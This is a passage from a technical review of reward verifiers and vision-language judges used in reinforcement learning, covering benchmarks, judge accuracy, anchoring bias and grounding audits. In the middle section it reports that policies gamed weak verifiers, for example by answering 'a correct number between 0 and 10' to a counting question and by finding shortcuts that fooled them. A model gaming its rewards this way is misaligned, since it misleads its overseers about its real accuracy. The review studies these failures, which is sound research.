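Finally, the output can be code. Given a screenshot of a web page, the policy writes code for the page, a browser renders it, and a verifier compares the result with the screenshot. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), a later report from the developers of the GLM models, includes this task in its reinforcement learning. The comparison has the same problems as pixel similarity, since a small shift can lower the score more than a wrong number does. It also misses everything that a static picture doesn't show, such as whether a "Buy" button works. The developers' own benchmark for building whole websites, Vision2Web, therefore tests function and appearance separately. Their model scored 31.0 on it, compared with 94.8 on Design2Code, a benchmark for reproducing a page from its picture.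 The two scores are not on the same scale, but they suggest that copying a page's appearance is easier than making it work.

In a May 2025 survey, Zhou and colleagues complained that reinforcement learning for multimodal models relied mainly on rule-based rewards and neglected questions without verifiable answers. This may weaken models on such questions, since *GLM-5V-Turbo* reports that abilities left out of reinforcement learning sometimes decline. Training on related tasks can help somewhat. The developers found that more training on locating objects also improved the model's performance in graphical interfaces, and that training on single-turn web-page coding supported longer coding sessions.

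### Partial credit for questions with several parts

Exam questions often have several parts, and an all-or-nothing rule wastes information. If the policy solves three of four parts, it gets the same 0 as a policy that solves none. *StructVRM* scores each part separately and averages:

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{mean}(s_j)$$

Here $k$ is the number of parts and $s_j$ lists a 0 or 1 for each blank in part $j$. Getting three of four parts right now earns 0.75. The paper also gives a second formula, which puts all the blanks into one list before averaging, and the two can disagree. Suppose there are two parts, one with a single blank filled correctly and the other with three blanks, all wrong. The first formula gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.25.

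A rule still handles multiple choice. For the rest, the Seed team trained a model on more than 200,000 graded answers to decide whether each part matches the reference in meaning or mathematically. The scheme is therefore only partly rule-based, but this judge has a much easier task than one that must look at a picture, because its prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, all as text. On a separate test set, it agreed with human experts 96.83% of the time.

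The full training recipe scored 79.2 on the team's own science benchmark, compared with 76.7 without the partial-credit verifier and 75.5 without any reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning matters more than the verifier. But removing reinforcement learning also removes the verifier's reward, so the two effects overlap. Reinforcement learning added nearly 4 points with the verifier and only about 1 without it. In all four subjects, free-form questions gained more from the verifier than multiple-choice questions did, as expected if partial credit is responsible. However, a language model also graded the benchmark, by comparing answers with references, so some of the gain could come from answers that suit this kind of grader.

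### A separate verifier for each domain

A general-purpose model needs all these rules at once, and they conflict. "43" and "43.0" should count as the same answer to a mathematics problem but as different answers to "what does the sign say?". The GLM developers therefore built a separate verifier for each domain, with shared code for common steps such as checking the format. They also recommend testing each verifier on the kinds of answers that models give in its domain.

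A rule has to find the final answer in a long piece of reasoning before it can check it. The developers require the policy to mark its answer, and the verifier compares only the marked part. They added special markers to the model's vocabulary because the usual LaTeX box command was hard to parse when the answer was itself a complex function call. They also considered having a language model extract the answer. This was easy for simple academic questions but often inaccurate across varied visual tasks, especially when the policy repeated itself or wrote at great length.

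| Domain | How the GLM verifier scores the answer |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Numbers within a tolerance; otherwise exact match or a language model |
| Text in images | Edit distance |
| Locating objects | Share of boxes above an IoU threshold |
| Graphical interfaces | Action and IoU for the next step; IoU for locating; exact or semantic match for questions |
| Long documents | A language model compares meanings |
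| Video | Exact match or a language model |

The language models are the weaker verifiers in this table. In pilot experiments, after more than 500 training steps, the policy learned to answer a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10". Some of the language-model verifiers accepted this answer, which an exact integer match would have rejected.

Weak verifiers can also do damage outside their own domains, even where the rule for checking answers is sound. In one experiment, the developers trained a model on several kinds of questions at once. They had carefully tuned the verifier for science and mathematics, but not the verifiers for other single-image questions and for multi-image questions. On the single-image questions, the model adjusted its answers to earn more reward without becoming more accurate. On the multi-image questions, it found shortcuts that repeatedly fooled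 the verifier. After about 150 steps, the reward for science and mathematics stopped rising, even though its own verifier was sound, and scores on three benchmarks for these subjects dropped sharply. The developers blame the multi-image verifier for the collapse, which is plausible, but the run can't separate its effect from that of the weak single-image verifier.

### Where rules stop

Laboratory reports from 2026 use rules for similar kinds of visual tasks. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) scores pointing and locating by overlap or distance, but uses GPT-OSS-120B, a text-only language model, to check answers to general visual questions. The Keye developers use rules for boxes, counts, text and mathematics with definite answers. They found no simple criterion for open questions about spatial relations, so they use a judge that returns −1, 0 or 1. A 72-billion-parameter vision-language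 model does much of the scoring in their general training, including for questions with a stored answer.

A rule can check a visual task when someone has recorded the relevant facts and the answer has a form that code can compare with them, regardless of the task's size or difficulty. A rule can check a long run on a computer if a script can read the final state, as in *UI-Mate*, while a one-sentence question about how two chairs are positioned in a room may need a judge.

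Even a perfect rule checks only the answer it receives. Suppose the bars in the sales chart stand at 38 and 52, and the policy reads them as 36 and 50. It subtracts, answers 14 and gets the full reward, so the update reinforces both misreadings. The task could also ask for the two bar values if someone had stored them, but no list of extra questions covers every way of misreading a picture.

The GLM developers acknowledge that their models sometimes reach correct answers through wrong steps. The Keye developers try to catch such cases by comparing the policy's full response with reference solutions that another model selected as reliable. This check is no longer a fixed rule, because it requires a model to assess the reasoning.

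## How does a judge's own perception limit its verdicts?

A judge without a stored answer has to rely on its own reading of the image. Given the prompt "three red cups on a wooden table, the left one upside down", the judge works out how many cups there are, what colour they are and which way up each one stands, then compares this reading with the prompt. If it misreads which way up the left cup stands, it rejects a correct image or accepts a wrong one, even though it makes the comparison correctly.

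A judge that misreads an image can still reach the right verdict by luck. Suppose the prompt asks for a wooden table with the left cup upside down, and the image shows the cup correctly but the table is plastic. A judge that mistakes the plastic for wood and sees the cup as upright will correctly reject the image, even though it misread both details.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, express the limit as a formula:

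$$J(x,r)=\varphi_r\big(\mathbf{1}\{\beta(x)=a(r)\}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $r$ is the text under judgment, $a(r)$ is the value the text gives for some detail, and $\beta(x)$ is the value the judge reads from the image. The bracket is 1 if the two values agree and 0 otherwise, and $\varphi_r$ converts it into a score that is higher for agreement. An edit that turns the left cup over in the image can make a true claim about it false. If the judge reads the same value from both images, the formula returns the same verdict, which must be wrong for one of them. A judge's verdicts therefore can't respond to such edits more often than its readings do. Khanbayov and Kurban use this result to interpret their Verdict Grounding Score, a test of whether verdicts follow changes in the image. The formula covers one detail at a time and leaves out judges that weigh several visual cues together.

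### What 95% accuracy per detail amounts to

Suppose a prompt lists ten details, and a judge is right 95% of the time about whether an image matches each one, with independent errors. The chance that it is right about all ten is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. If it accepts an image only when it finds all ten correct, it will therefore accept about 60% of perfect images.

A more lenient judge could allow one apparent miss. It then accepts 91% of perfect images (0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹), but it also accepts many images with a real flaw:

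| | Judge demands all ten | Judge allows one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a perfect image | 60% | 91% |
| Accepts an image with one wrong detail | 3% | 65% |
| Precision, if half the images are perfect and half have one wrong detail | 95% | 59% |

Most of the 65% comes from cases in which the judge reads all ten details correctly, detects the flaw and accepts the image anyway. The allowance is meant to compensate for the judge's misreadings, but the judge can't distinguish a misreading from a real flaw. To accept 90% of perfect images while requiring all ten details, it would have to read each detail correctly about 99% of the time.

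Real errors are probably not independent, since a dark or crowded picture makes many details hard to read at once. With 95% accuracy per detail, the strict judge could accept anywhere from 50% of perfect images, if it never misreads two details in the same image, to 95%, if its misreadings all fall on the same 5% of images.

### Why an exact rule does not remove the limit

The rule that the bowl must stand to the right of every cup is exact, but when the picture is a photograph, a model has to supply the four place numbers. If it gets each one right 95% of the time, and the errors are again independent, it gets all four right only 81% of the time. Some misreadings don't change the verdict, such as putting a cup in place 2 instead of place 3 when the bowl is in place 9. But if the model confuses the bowl with the last cup, a correct picture fails the rule.

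The same thing happens if the policy's task is to draw the sales chart. Code can check that the third bar is 14 higher than the second, but if a model reads the bars as 36 and 52 instead of 38 and 52, the code computes a difference of 16 and rejects a correct chart. The code compares the numbers it receives correctly, but it can't check how well they match the picture.

The method of extracting values can change results even when the answers are text. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about several images, scored the same answers from 21 models with its own scoring program and with the official programs of eight older benchmarks. Switching programs changed the accuracy on a benchmark by up to 17.5 percentage points and reversed the order of up to 25 of the 210 pairs of models.

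### How accurate current judges are

The 95% figure above is invented. The most detailed measurements of real judges come from *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), though it scores whole verdicts and not single details. The benchmark has 4,000 pairs of responses, 1,000 for each of four tasks: generating an image from text, editing an image, writing an answer that mixes text and images, and reasoning about images. The judge must pick the response that people preferred.

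For the three generation tasks, nine models first judged every pair, and Hu and colleagues dropped those on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed, because such pairs do little to distinguish one judge from another. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. Hu and colleagues also dropped pairs with widely differing ratings or no clear preference, which left about half of the annotated pairs. For the reasoning questions, which have known answers, the preferred response has the correct answer and reasoning that all three annotators accepted, while the other has a wrong answer or seriously flawed reasoning. Each judge sees every pair twice, once in each order, so that favouring the first response doesn't help it.

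Guessing gives about 50%. These are some of the results, as the percentage of verdicts that match the human preference:

| Judge | Text to image | Editing | Text with images | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |
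| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4 | 57.1 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.9 |

The reward model ImageReward scored only 54.0% on text-to-image pairs. Hu and colleagues suspect that such models were trained on images from older generators and perform poorly on images from newer ones.

Human annotators agree with one another more than 90% of the time, and 95.6% of the time on the generation tasks. These rates come from a set that excludes contested pairs and pairs that judges found easy. On an unfiltered set, people would agree less often and judges would probably score higher. The gap between 76% and 95% is therefore specific to pairs that are clear to people but difficult for models.

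Poor perception does not explain the whole gap. In the reasoning task, GPT-5 agreed with the annotators 88.2% of the time when they preferred an answer with images to one without, but only 38.9% of the time when they preferred the text-only answer. Misreading pictures alone should not push agreement below 50%, so GPT-5 seems to favour answers that contain images.

Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of text-to-image pairs when the images came from different generators, but on only 70.4% when both came from the same one. The lower figure may be the most relevant result for training, because GRPO compares attempts by a single policy.

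Later scores are only slightly higher. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) reports an average of 77.0% for a small judge trained for the purpose. On the editing task, *RubricRM* (2026) reports 74.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 68.5% for GPT-5.4 and 75.4% for its own 9-billion-parameter judge. GPT-5.4's score is lower than the 73.8% that Hu and colleagues measured for the older GPT-5. This suggests that the two tests used different prompts or settings, so differences of a few points between papers mean little. For text-to-image pairs, Wizwand's collection of published results, *Human Preference Agreement on MM-RewardBench2 T2I*, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 75.1%, or 78.9% with automatically written rubrics. None of these comparisons includes newer models such as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6-Sol.

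This benchmark's predecessor, *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), covered only text answers about images. The best judges it tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72%. The newer benchmark uses harder tasks, so similar scores on the two don't mean that judges have stopped improving.

A judge with 72% accuracy can still be useful. When GPT-5 chose the best of eight images from the generator FLUX, the score on a separate text-to-image benchmark rose from 73% to 79%. But the judge only selected among finished images, and no policy had been trained to produce images the judge accepts.

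### When policy and judge make the same mistakes

Developers often build the policy and the judge from the same base model. Hu and colleagues tested four evaluators built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Cho and colleagues tested 22 public variants of the same model, most of them trained further with reinforcement learning. If one of these variants is the policy and one of the evaluators is its judge, both started with the same vision encoder and the same tendencies to misread images.

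This weakens the evidence that their agreement provides. Suppose policy and judge each misread 10% of images, and that when both misread an image they arrive at the same wrong answer:

| Errors of policy and judge | How often they agree | How often an agreed answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 82% | 99% |
| Half of them shared | 90% | 94% |
| All shared | 100% | 90% |

The judge in the bottom row agrees with every answer and adds nothing, because the policy was already right 90% of the time without it. Ranking the three judges by agreement rate alone would put them in the wrong order. During training, each misreading the judge shares with the policy earns the full reward, and the update makes that misreading more likely.

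Few studies directly measure the errors that a policy shares with its judge, but there is evidence that a judge repeats its own errors. Hu and colleagues had judges vote up to nine times on the same pair and took the majority verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 72.5%, the largest gain of any model, and the Qwen3-VL models didn't improve. If each vote had an independent 71.3% chance of being right on every pair, the majority of nine would be right about 92% of the time. So most mistakes recur when the same model judges the same pair again. Some may be stable differences in taste rather than misreadings, since the benchmark measures preferences.

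Shared training data can have a similar effect. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) examines VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for judges in which 326 of 1,247 pairs also occur in RLAIF-V, a public training set. Judges trained on RLAIF-V scored 80% on the overlapping pairs, while models not trained on it scored 60% to 64%. On the other 921 pairs, the trained judges' lead disappeared. They had learned the verdicts for the overlapping pairs, and a policy trained on the same data could have learned them too.

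Using models from different developers should reduce the overlap, though the models may still have learned from similar web data. Cho and colleagues used two models from different families to audit their benchmark questions and had a person settle the disagreements. This procedure still misses errors that both models make.

### Plausible text against the picture

A written answer about an image can mislead its judge. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the term perceptual judgment bias for a judge's tendency not to penalize an answer that reads well but contradicts the image.

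They start from a correct answer and have a model write two altered versions of it. To illustrate with the three cups, suppose the question is how many cups remain if someone takes one away:

- Correct answer: "There are three cups on the table, so two remain."
- Visual error only: "There are four cups on the table, so three remain."
- Visual error and faulty reasoning: "There are four cups on the table, so five remain."

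The visual errors involve details such as colour, number or position. Park and colleagues call them visual perturbations, though they change the text of the answer, not the picture. The judge should score the correct answer above the altered one, and a tie counts as an error.

Existing judges preferred the correct answer more than 80% of the time when the wrong answer contained both a visual error and a reasoning error. Their accuracy fell by over 10% when the wrong answer contained only the visual error. Much of their apparent skill at catching wrong answers therefore came from spotting bad reasoning, which they can do without the picture.

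Park and colleagues then asked the judges direct questions about the same pictures. If a judge failed the question, they attributed its wrong verdict to poor perception. If it answered correctly but failed to mark down the false answer, they attributed the verdict to anchoring, meaning the judge relied on the answer's description instead of its own reading of the picture.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Errors from poor perception | Errors from anchoring |
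|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| The same Flex-Judge after training | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

More than half of the two original judges' errors fall under anchoring. The split between perception and anchoring errors is approximate, because a perception error is counted as anchoring if the judge guesses the direct question correctly. A short question about one detail may also be easier than checking every claim in an answer, so a correct reply doesn't prove that the judge read the detail while scoring.

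To train a better judge, Park and colleagues took about 3,000 examples from an existing collection of preferred and rejected answers, removed any that overlapped with their tests, and wrote the two altered versions of each preferred answer. This relies on the observation that models are better at inserting a small visual error on request than at finding one. A program compared each altered answer with the known correct one and discarded those in which the intended detail hadn't changed.

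The judge learned with GRPO to rank the three versions from the correct one to the one that is wrong in two ways. The right order gets a reward of 1, and each pair in the wrong order lowers the reward by a third, so the exact reverse gets 0. Park and colleagues created the errors, so they know the right order in advance, and a rule can score the judge's rankings during training without human verdicts.

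As the table shows, training cut Flex-Judge's errors on purely visual changes from 23.5% to 14.3%. These test answers came from the same kind of editing as the training data, but the judge also improved on a general benchmark of 14 tasks, where the correlation between its scores and human scores rose from 0.404 to 0.466. Park and colleagues describe this as a 15% gain, relative to the starting value. For another model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, the distance between its rankings and human rankings fell from 0.498 to 0.444, or 11%.

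They also describe the trained judges as comparable to GPT-4o in single scores, where GPT-4o has an average correlation of 0.439. That figure is the plain mean of GPT-4o's 14 task scores, but the averages reported for Flex-Judge are not plain means. The plain means of its printed scores are 0.30 before training and 0.35 after. The improvement is still about as large as reported, but GPT-4o remains ahead.

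How much the specially altered answers contributed is also unclear. In a comparison with 10,000 examples per version, ordinary preferred and rejected answers alone raised Flex-Judge's correlation from 0.404 to 0.454. Replacing them with the altered answers brought it to 0.458, and rewarding the order of all three brought it to 0.476. Most of the gain in single scores therefore came from ordinary preference data. The altered answers may matter more for catching purely visual errors, but the published comparison didn't test this.

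### Never perceived, or perceived and outweighed?

The two kinds of error in this study correspond to a wider dispute about vision-language models. In these models, a network called the vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers called visual tokens, and a language model processes these tokens together with the text. The encoder can lose a detail, so the language model never receives it. The detail can also be present in the tokens, but the language model instead gives the answer that its training text makes likely.

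*SemVink* (2025) provides evidence that visual information can be lost during perception. None of the tested models could recognize content hidden in optical illusions, but nearly every answer was correct after a program shrank the images. The language models could evidently name the content once it reached them in a suitable form. The paper attributes the failures to highly repetitive encoder output at high resolution, which obscures the hidden content. However, the images were designed to be deceptive, and shrinking images would make most small details harder to see.

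The evidence for the other side comes mainly from probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal numbers to find out what information they contain. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested models on very simple visual questions, such as whether two circles overlap. The full models often failed, although probes on their encoders could extract enough information to solve the tasks. According to *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), Stephanie Fu and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 on a range of visual tasks. The encoders' output supported better answers than the full models gave, and the researchers located the bottleneck in how the language model uses that output.

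More recent studies show how large this gap can be. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the slant and curvature of textured surfaces. A probe on the model's encoder identified the direction of curvature with 96% accuracy, yet the model's own answers were poor without further training. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) offers an explanation. Models were much better at matching items across images when the items had familiar names, even when the visual tokens contained enough information to match unnamed ones. Training on the matching task improved performance on shapes the models had never seen, which suggests that the weakness is a learned shortcut rather than a fixed limit.

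In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to count both kinds of failure. They asked two models about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they used a probe to check whether its visual tokens located the object and favoured the correct value, such as "yellow", over the alternatives. The probe found this evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

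A probe can also report evidence that isn't there, so Veikherman and colleagues derive a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors with evidence present, $n$ the share in which the probe finds nothing, and $t$ the rate at which it finds nothing when there is nothing to find. Errors without evidence make up a share $1-\mu$, so $n$ is at least $(1-\mu)\,t$, and therefore

$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{n}{t}$$

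Nobody can observe $t$ directly, so Veikherman and colleagues substitute $n_-$, the share of images in which the probe finds nothing after they add noise to the object. They assume that $n_-$ is no higher than $t$, because some evidence survives the noise, so the resulting bound is cautious. For LLaVA, $n$ is 15.6%, and the reported bound of 77.5% implies that $n_-$ is about 69%. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

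In a further test, they increased the language model's attention to the region that contained the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their interpretation that the model had usable evidence, but about three quarters of the errors in the first group remained.

These results are good evidence that unused information is the larger problem for simple properties of visible objects, at least in the two models tested. They are weaker evidence about tiny text, hidden objects or exact positions. The probe also had an advantage over the model because it was given the object's location from a human annotation. And a probe can succeed without the picture if some answers are more common than others. *Seen but Unsaid* cites work showing that probes can overstate a model's use of the image unless researchers repeat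 the test with the image removed.

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), many models gave the same answer to a classic visual illusion even after researchers changed the picture so that the correct answer was different. A model might have detected the change but still recalled the famous answer, or it might have failed to detect the change. The paper lists both dominant language habits and low image resolution among the possible causes.

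The length of the response may matter too. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which models invented objects in long captions but, when asked directly, correctly denied that they were there. They argue that a model's attention to the image fades as it writes. This would help explain anchoring, since a judge usually writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

Khanbayov and Kurban point out that the cause of the error makes no difference to the limit on verdicts, because the verdict uses $\beta(x)$, which is wrong either way. The cause does matter for repairing a judge. If the encoder has lost a detail, the judge needs a better encoder or a clearer view of the image, while training the language model can help when the detail is present but unused.

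### Comparing several images

Most of the probe studies used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and frontier models may perceive more. Cho and colleagues recently selected 400 questions that require evidence from more than one image, and the best proprietary model answered 68% correctly. The questions test reasoning as well as perception. They were also the hardest ones for open models, so the score would be higher on a typical set.

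A judge of image edits has to compare the pictures before and after. Cho and colleagues found that when a question needs several images, models often answer from just one. They tested three open models and compared each wrong answer with the answers the same model gave when it could see only one image. Between 75% and 85% of the wrong answers matched a one-image answer, while wrong options chosen at random would match about half the time. A judge with this habit might approve an edited photograph that looks good by itself without noticing that the edit also removed a person from the background.

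## How can one test whether a judge uses the image?

A judge could agree with people about which of two answers is better without looking at the image, because the answer that describes the image correctly is often also better written. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of answers to questions about images, once with the image and once without it. On the benchmark MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o chose the answer that people preferred 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. On VL-RewardBench, the image raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 57.9% to 61.1%. None of the judges gained more than about 4 points on either benchmark.

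Zou and colleagues then had GPT-4o mark the more informative answer in each pair, the one that added detail or explanation to a minimal reply. People preferred that answer in 68% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, and when GPT-4o judged those pairs, it agreed with them 85.3% of the time. In the other 32%, it agreed only 26.3% of the time. If the more informative answer were the worse one in half of all pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 56%, little better than guessing. Because GPT-4o both labeled and judged the pairs, these results may exaggerate its bias, but Gemini 2.5 Flash also did 40.6 points worse on the second group.

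Training on such pairs can teach the same shortcut. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports that multimodal reward models lose little accuracy without images when the test pairs resemble the training pairs, but that the text-only shortcuts fail on other kinds of data.

A small loss of accuracy when the image is removed doesn't prove that a judge ignores the image, because the judge can still choose correctly from the wording if both favour the same answer. A better test would compare individual verdicts when the image changes and the text stays the same.

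### Blank and swapped images

The simplest test is to replace the image with a blank one, or with an image from another question, and count how often the verdict changes. Khanbayov and Kurban ran both versions. Four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank and 57% when it came from another question. For four open-weight general-purpose judges, the figures were 24% and 41%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the largest difference, changing 90% of its verdicts with a blank image and 33% with an image from another question.

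An unrelated chart supports a claim about the sales chart no more than a blank page does. A judge that reacts strongly to the blank page but weakly to the unrelated chart may be responding more to the presence of an image than to its content. Some of the unchanged verdicts may still be right, because an unrelated image can happen to give the same answer, especially to a yes-or-no question.

Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, found clearer evidence that an image's presence alone matters. They asked 13 judges to label phrases such as "kicked the bucket" as literal or figurative, and told them to use only the sentence. Compared with no image, an image that matched the sentence's meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and an image of the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. When the two images led to different labels, the labels matched the meanings shown only 37%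 of the time. A blank-image test would count all these changes as use of the image, although the judges weren't following what it showed. Agreement with human annotators stayed at about 54% throughout, so an accuracy test would have missed the changes.

It helps to count verdicts on correct and incorrect answers separately. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measure how well a judge tells them apart with

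$$d' = z(\text{share of wrong answers rejected}) - z(\text{share of correct answers rejected})$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A judge that rejects more of everything raises both terms, so $d'$ need not improve. Blank images lowered $d'$ in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and type of explanation, which is good evidence that the images helped.

Persuasive text swayed these judges even though they used the image. Across 14 judges, adding a plausible justification to a wrong answer cut the rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7%, with the image still available. The rejection rate for correct answers also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6%. On average, the judges became more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong.

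### An edit that makes a false claim true

Khanbayov and Kurban edit a single detail in the image so that the correct verdict changes. This tests whether a judge notices that particular detail, which a blank image can't do because it removes every detail at once.

The sales chart has bars at 38 and 52. The auditor starts with a clean reasoning trace, in which the third quarter reached 52 and the difference is 14. In a corrupted copy, the third quarter reached 49 and the difference is 11. The arithmetic is right in both, so only the chart shows which trace is false. The auditor then redraws the third bar at 49 and gives the judge the corrupted trace again. The trace is now true, so a judge that rejected it before should accept it.

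Some verdicts change for no good reason, so the auditor also saves the original chart again in a form that preserves its content. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is the difference between the two rates of change:

$$\mathrm{VGS} = \Delta_{\text{flip}} - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{flip}}$ is the share of verdicts that change after the truth-changing edit, and $\Delta_{\text{null}}$ is the share that change after the harmless re-encoding. If 45 of 100 verdicts change after the edit and 5 change after the re-encoding, the score is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and one that always gives the correct verdict scores 1.

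A second measure, the grounded-error detection rate (GEDR), uses only the unedited image. It is how often the judge scores the clean trace above the corrupted one. If the two traces are equally plausible as text, a judge that can't see the chart should score the clean one higher at most half the time, and less often if it gives many ties.

### Why a low score can be a false alarm

A judge that ignores the chart keeps its verdict after the edit, but so does one that looks at the chart and still reads the redrawn bar as 52. Both judges therefore get a low VGS.

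The detection rate helps separate them. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of original images in which the judge reads the relevant detail correctly, and $\pi_2$ the same share for edited images. Assume, as in the formula for a judge's perception, that the judge approves a claim if the claim matches its own reading. On the original chart, a judge that reads the bar as 52 prefers the clean trace, one that reads 49 prefers the corrupted trace, and one that reads 45 finds both wrong and gives a tie. The judge therefore prefers the clean trace exactly when it reads the bar correctly, so GEDR equals $\pi_1$.

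Now keep the corrupted trace and edit the chart. If the judge never misreads the original bar as exactly 49, it always rejects the trace at first. After the edit it accepts the trace only if it reads 49, which is now correct. The share of changed verdicts is therefore $\pi_2$, and VGS equals $\pi_2 - \Delta_{\text{null}}$. Subtracting gives the identity

$$\underbrace{\pi_1 - \pi_2}_{\text{missed edits}} = (\mathrm{GEDR} - \mathrm{VGS}) - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

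Gemini 3.5 Flash has an average GEDR of 0.87 and an average VGS of 0.70, a gap of 0.17. Harmless re-encoding accounts for about 0.03 of that gap, and missed edits account for the remaining 0.14.

Khanbayov and Kurban describe this quantity as the rate at which a judge reads the original detail but fails on the edited one. Strictly, it is that rate minus the rate of the reverse case. If a judge read 20% of the details correctly only before the edit and another 6% only after it, the identity would also give 0.14, although the rate they describe would be 0.20.

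### Nine judges on four datasets

The audit covers 242 items. There are 100 from ChartQA, where the edit changes the height of a bar, and 104 from HallusionBench, whose questions tend to provoke visual errors. Another 16 come from MathVista and ask yes-or-no questions about bar charts. The last 22 come from ScienceQA and ask for the capital of a state highlighted on a map of the United States. The table gives each judge's average over the four datasets:

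| Judge | VGS | GEDR | Missed edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

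VisualPRM-8B is a trained process reward model, and the others are general-purpose models. Overall, 41% of verdicts changed after a truth-changing edit and about 4% after a harmless re-encoding, so the judges were not reacting to just any change in the file. On ChartQA and HallusionBench, the median ratio of $\pi_2$ to $\pi_1$ was 0.54. By this estimate, the typical judge's verdict followed only about half as many edits as its detection rate would suggest.

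The averages give the 16 MathVista items as much weight as the 100 from ChartQA, and they hide large differences between tasks. GPT-4o has a VGS of 0.95 on the maps but 0.27 on ChartQA.

### How strong is the evidence for false alarms?

A VGS below 0.20 might lead an auditor to discard the judge. Khanbayov and Kurban count this as a false alarm if the judge's GEDR is above 0.5, which happened in six of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset. The clearest case is Llama-3.2-Vision on the maps, with a GEDR of 1.00 and a VGS of 0.00.

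That result rests on 22 items, but chance is unlikely to explain the detection rate. In a separate run without images, the five open-weight judges reached at most 0.64 on these items, and a judge with that success rate would get all 22 right about once in 18,000 tries. The score of zero is less precise, because a judge that changes its verdict on 12% of such items could still show no changes in a sample of 22.

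The zero also has a simpler cause than a missed edit. Llama's average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edit, but its scores rarely crossed the threshold between accepting and rejecting, so its verdicts stayed the same. If those scores are for the corrupted trace, they moved in the wrong direction, because the edit had made that trace true.

Most of the other five cases are weak. Llama's GEDR on ChartQA is 0.51, only one item above half. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 reach 0.56 and 0.58 on HallusionBench, where one open-weight judge got 0.60 without any image. InternVL3's 0.56 on MathVista is nine items out of 16. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.71 on HallusionBench is well above the rates that judges reached without images. The audit therefore shows that false alarms can occur but gives little idea of how common they are.

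The derivation also assumes that a misreading of the original never matches the injected false value. This fails for yes-or-no attributes, the only kind in HallusionBench and MathVista, because with two possible values a misreading always matches. Suppose a judge reads 80% of the original images and 80% of the edited images correctly, with independent errors. Its verdict changes when both readings are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), so $\Delta_{\text{flip}}$ is 0.68. GEDR is 0.80, and if re-encoding changes no verdicts, the identity gives 0.12 for missed edits, although the edits didn't make the images any harder to read. The table's figures for missed edits include this error, since half the datasets have yes-or-no attributes.

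Eight of the nine judges are a generation old. The newer one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, has the highest VGS. This fits the idea that better perception makes edits harder to miss, but one model can't establish a trend. Khanbayov and Kurban noticed that VGS tended to be lower than GEDR before they derived a reason for it. Then, before testing another judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, they wrote down a prediction that it would show the same pattern, and it did on all four datasets.

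If judges miss edits because the changes are hard to see, they should respond to larger changes more often. This prediction also failed for three of the four judges tested on bars altered by different amounts. Size may be a poor measure of how visible a change is, but the result leaves the cause of the missed edits open.

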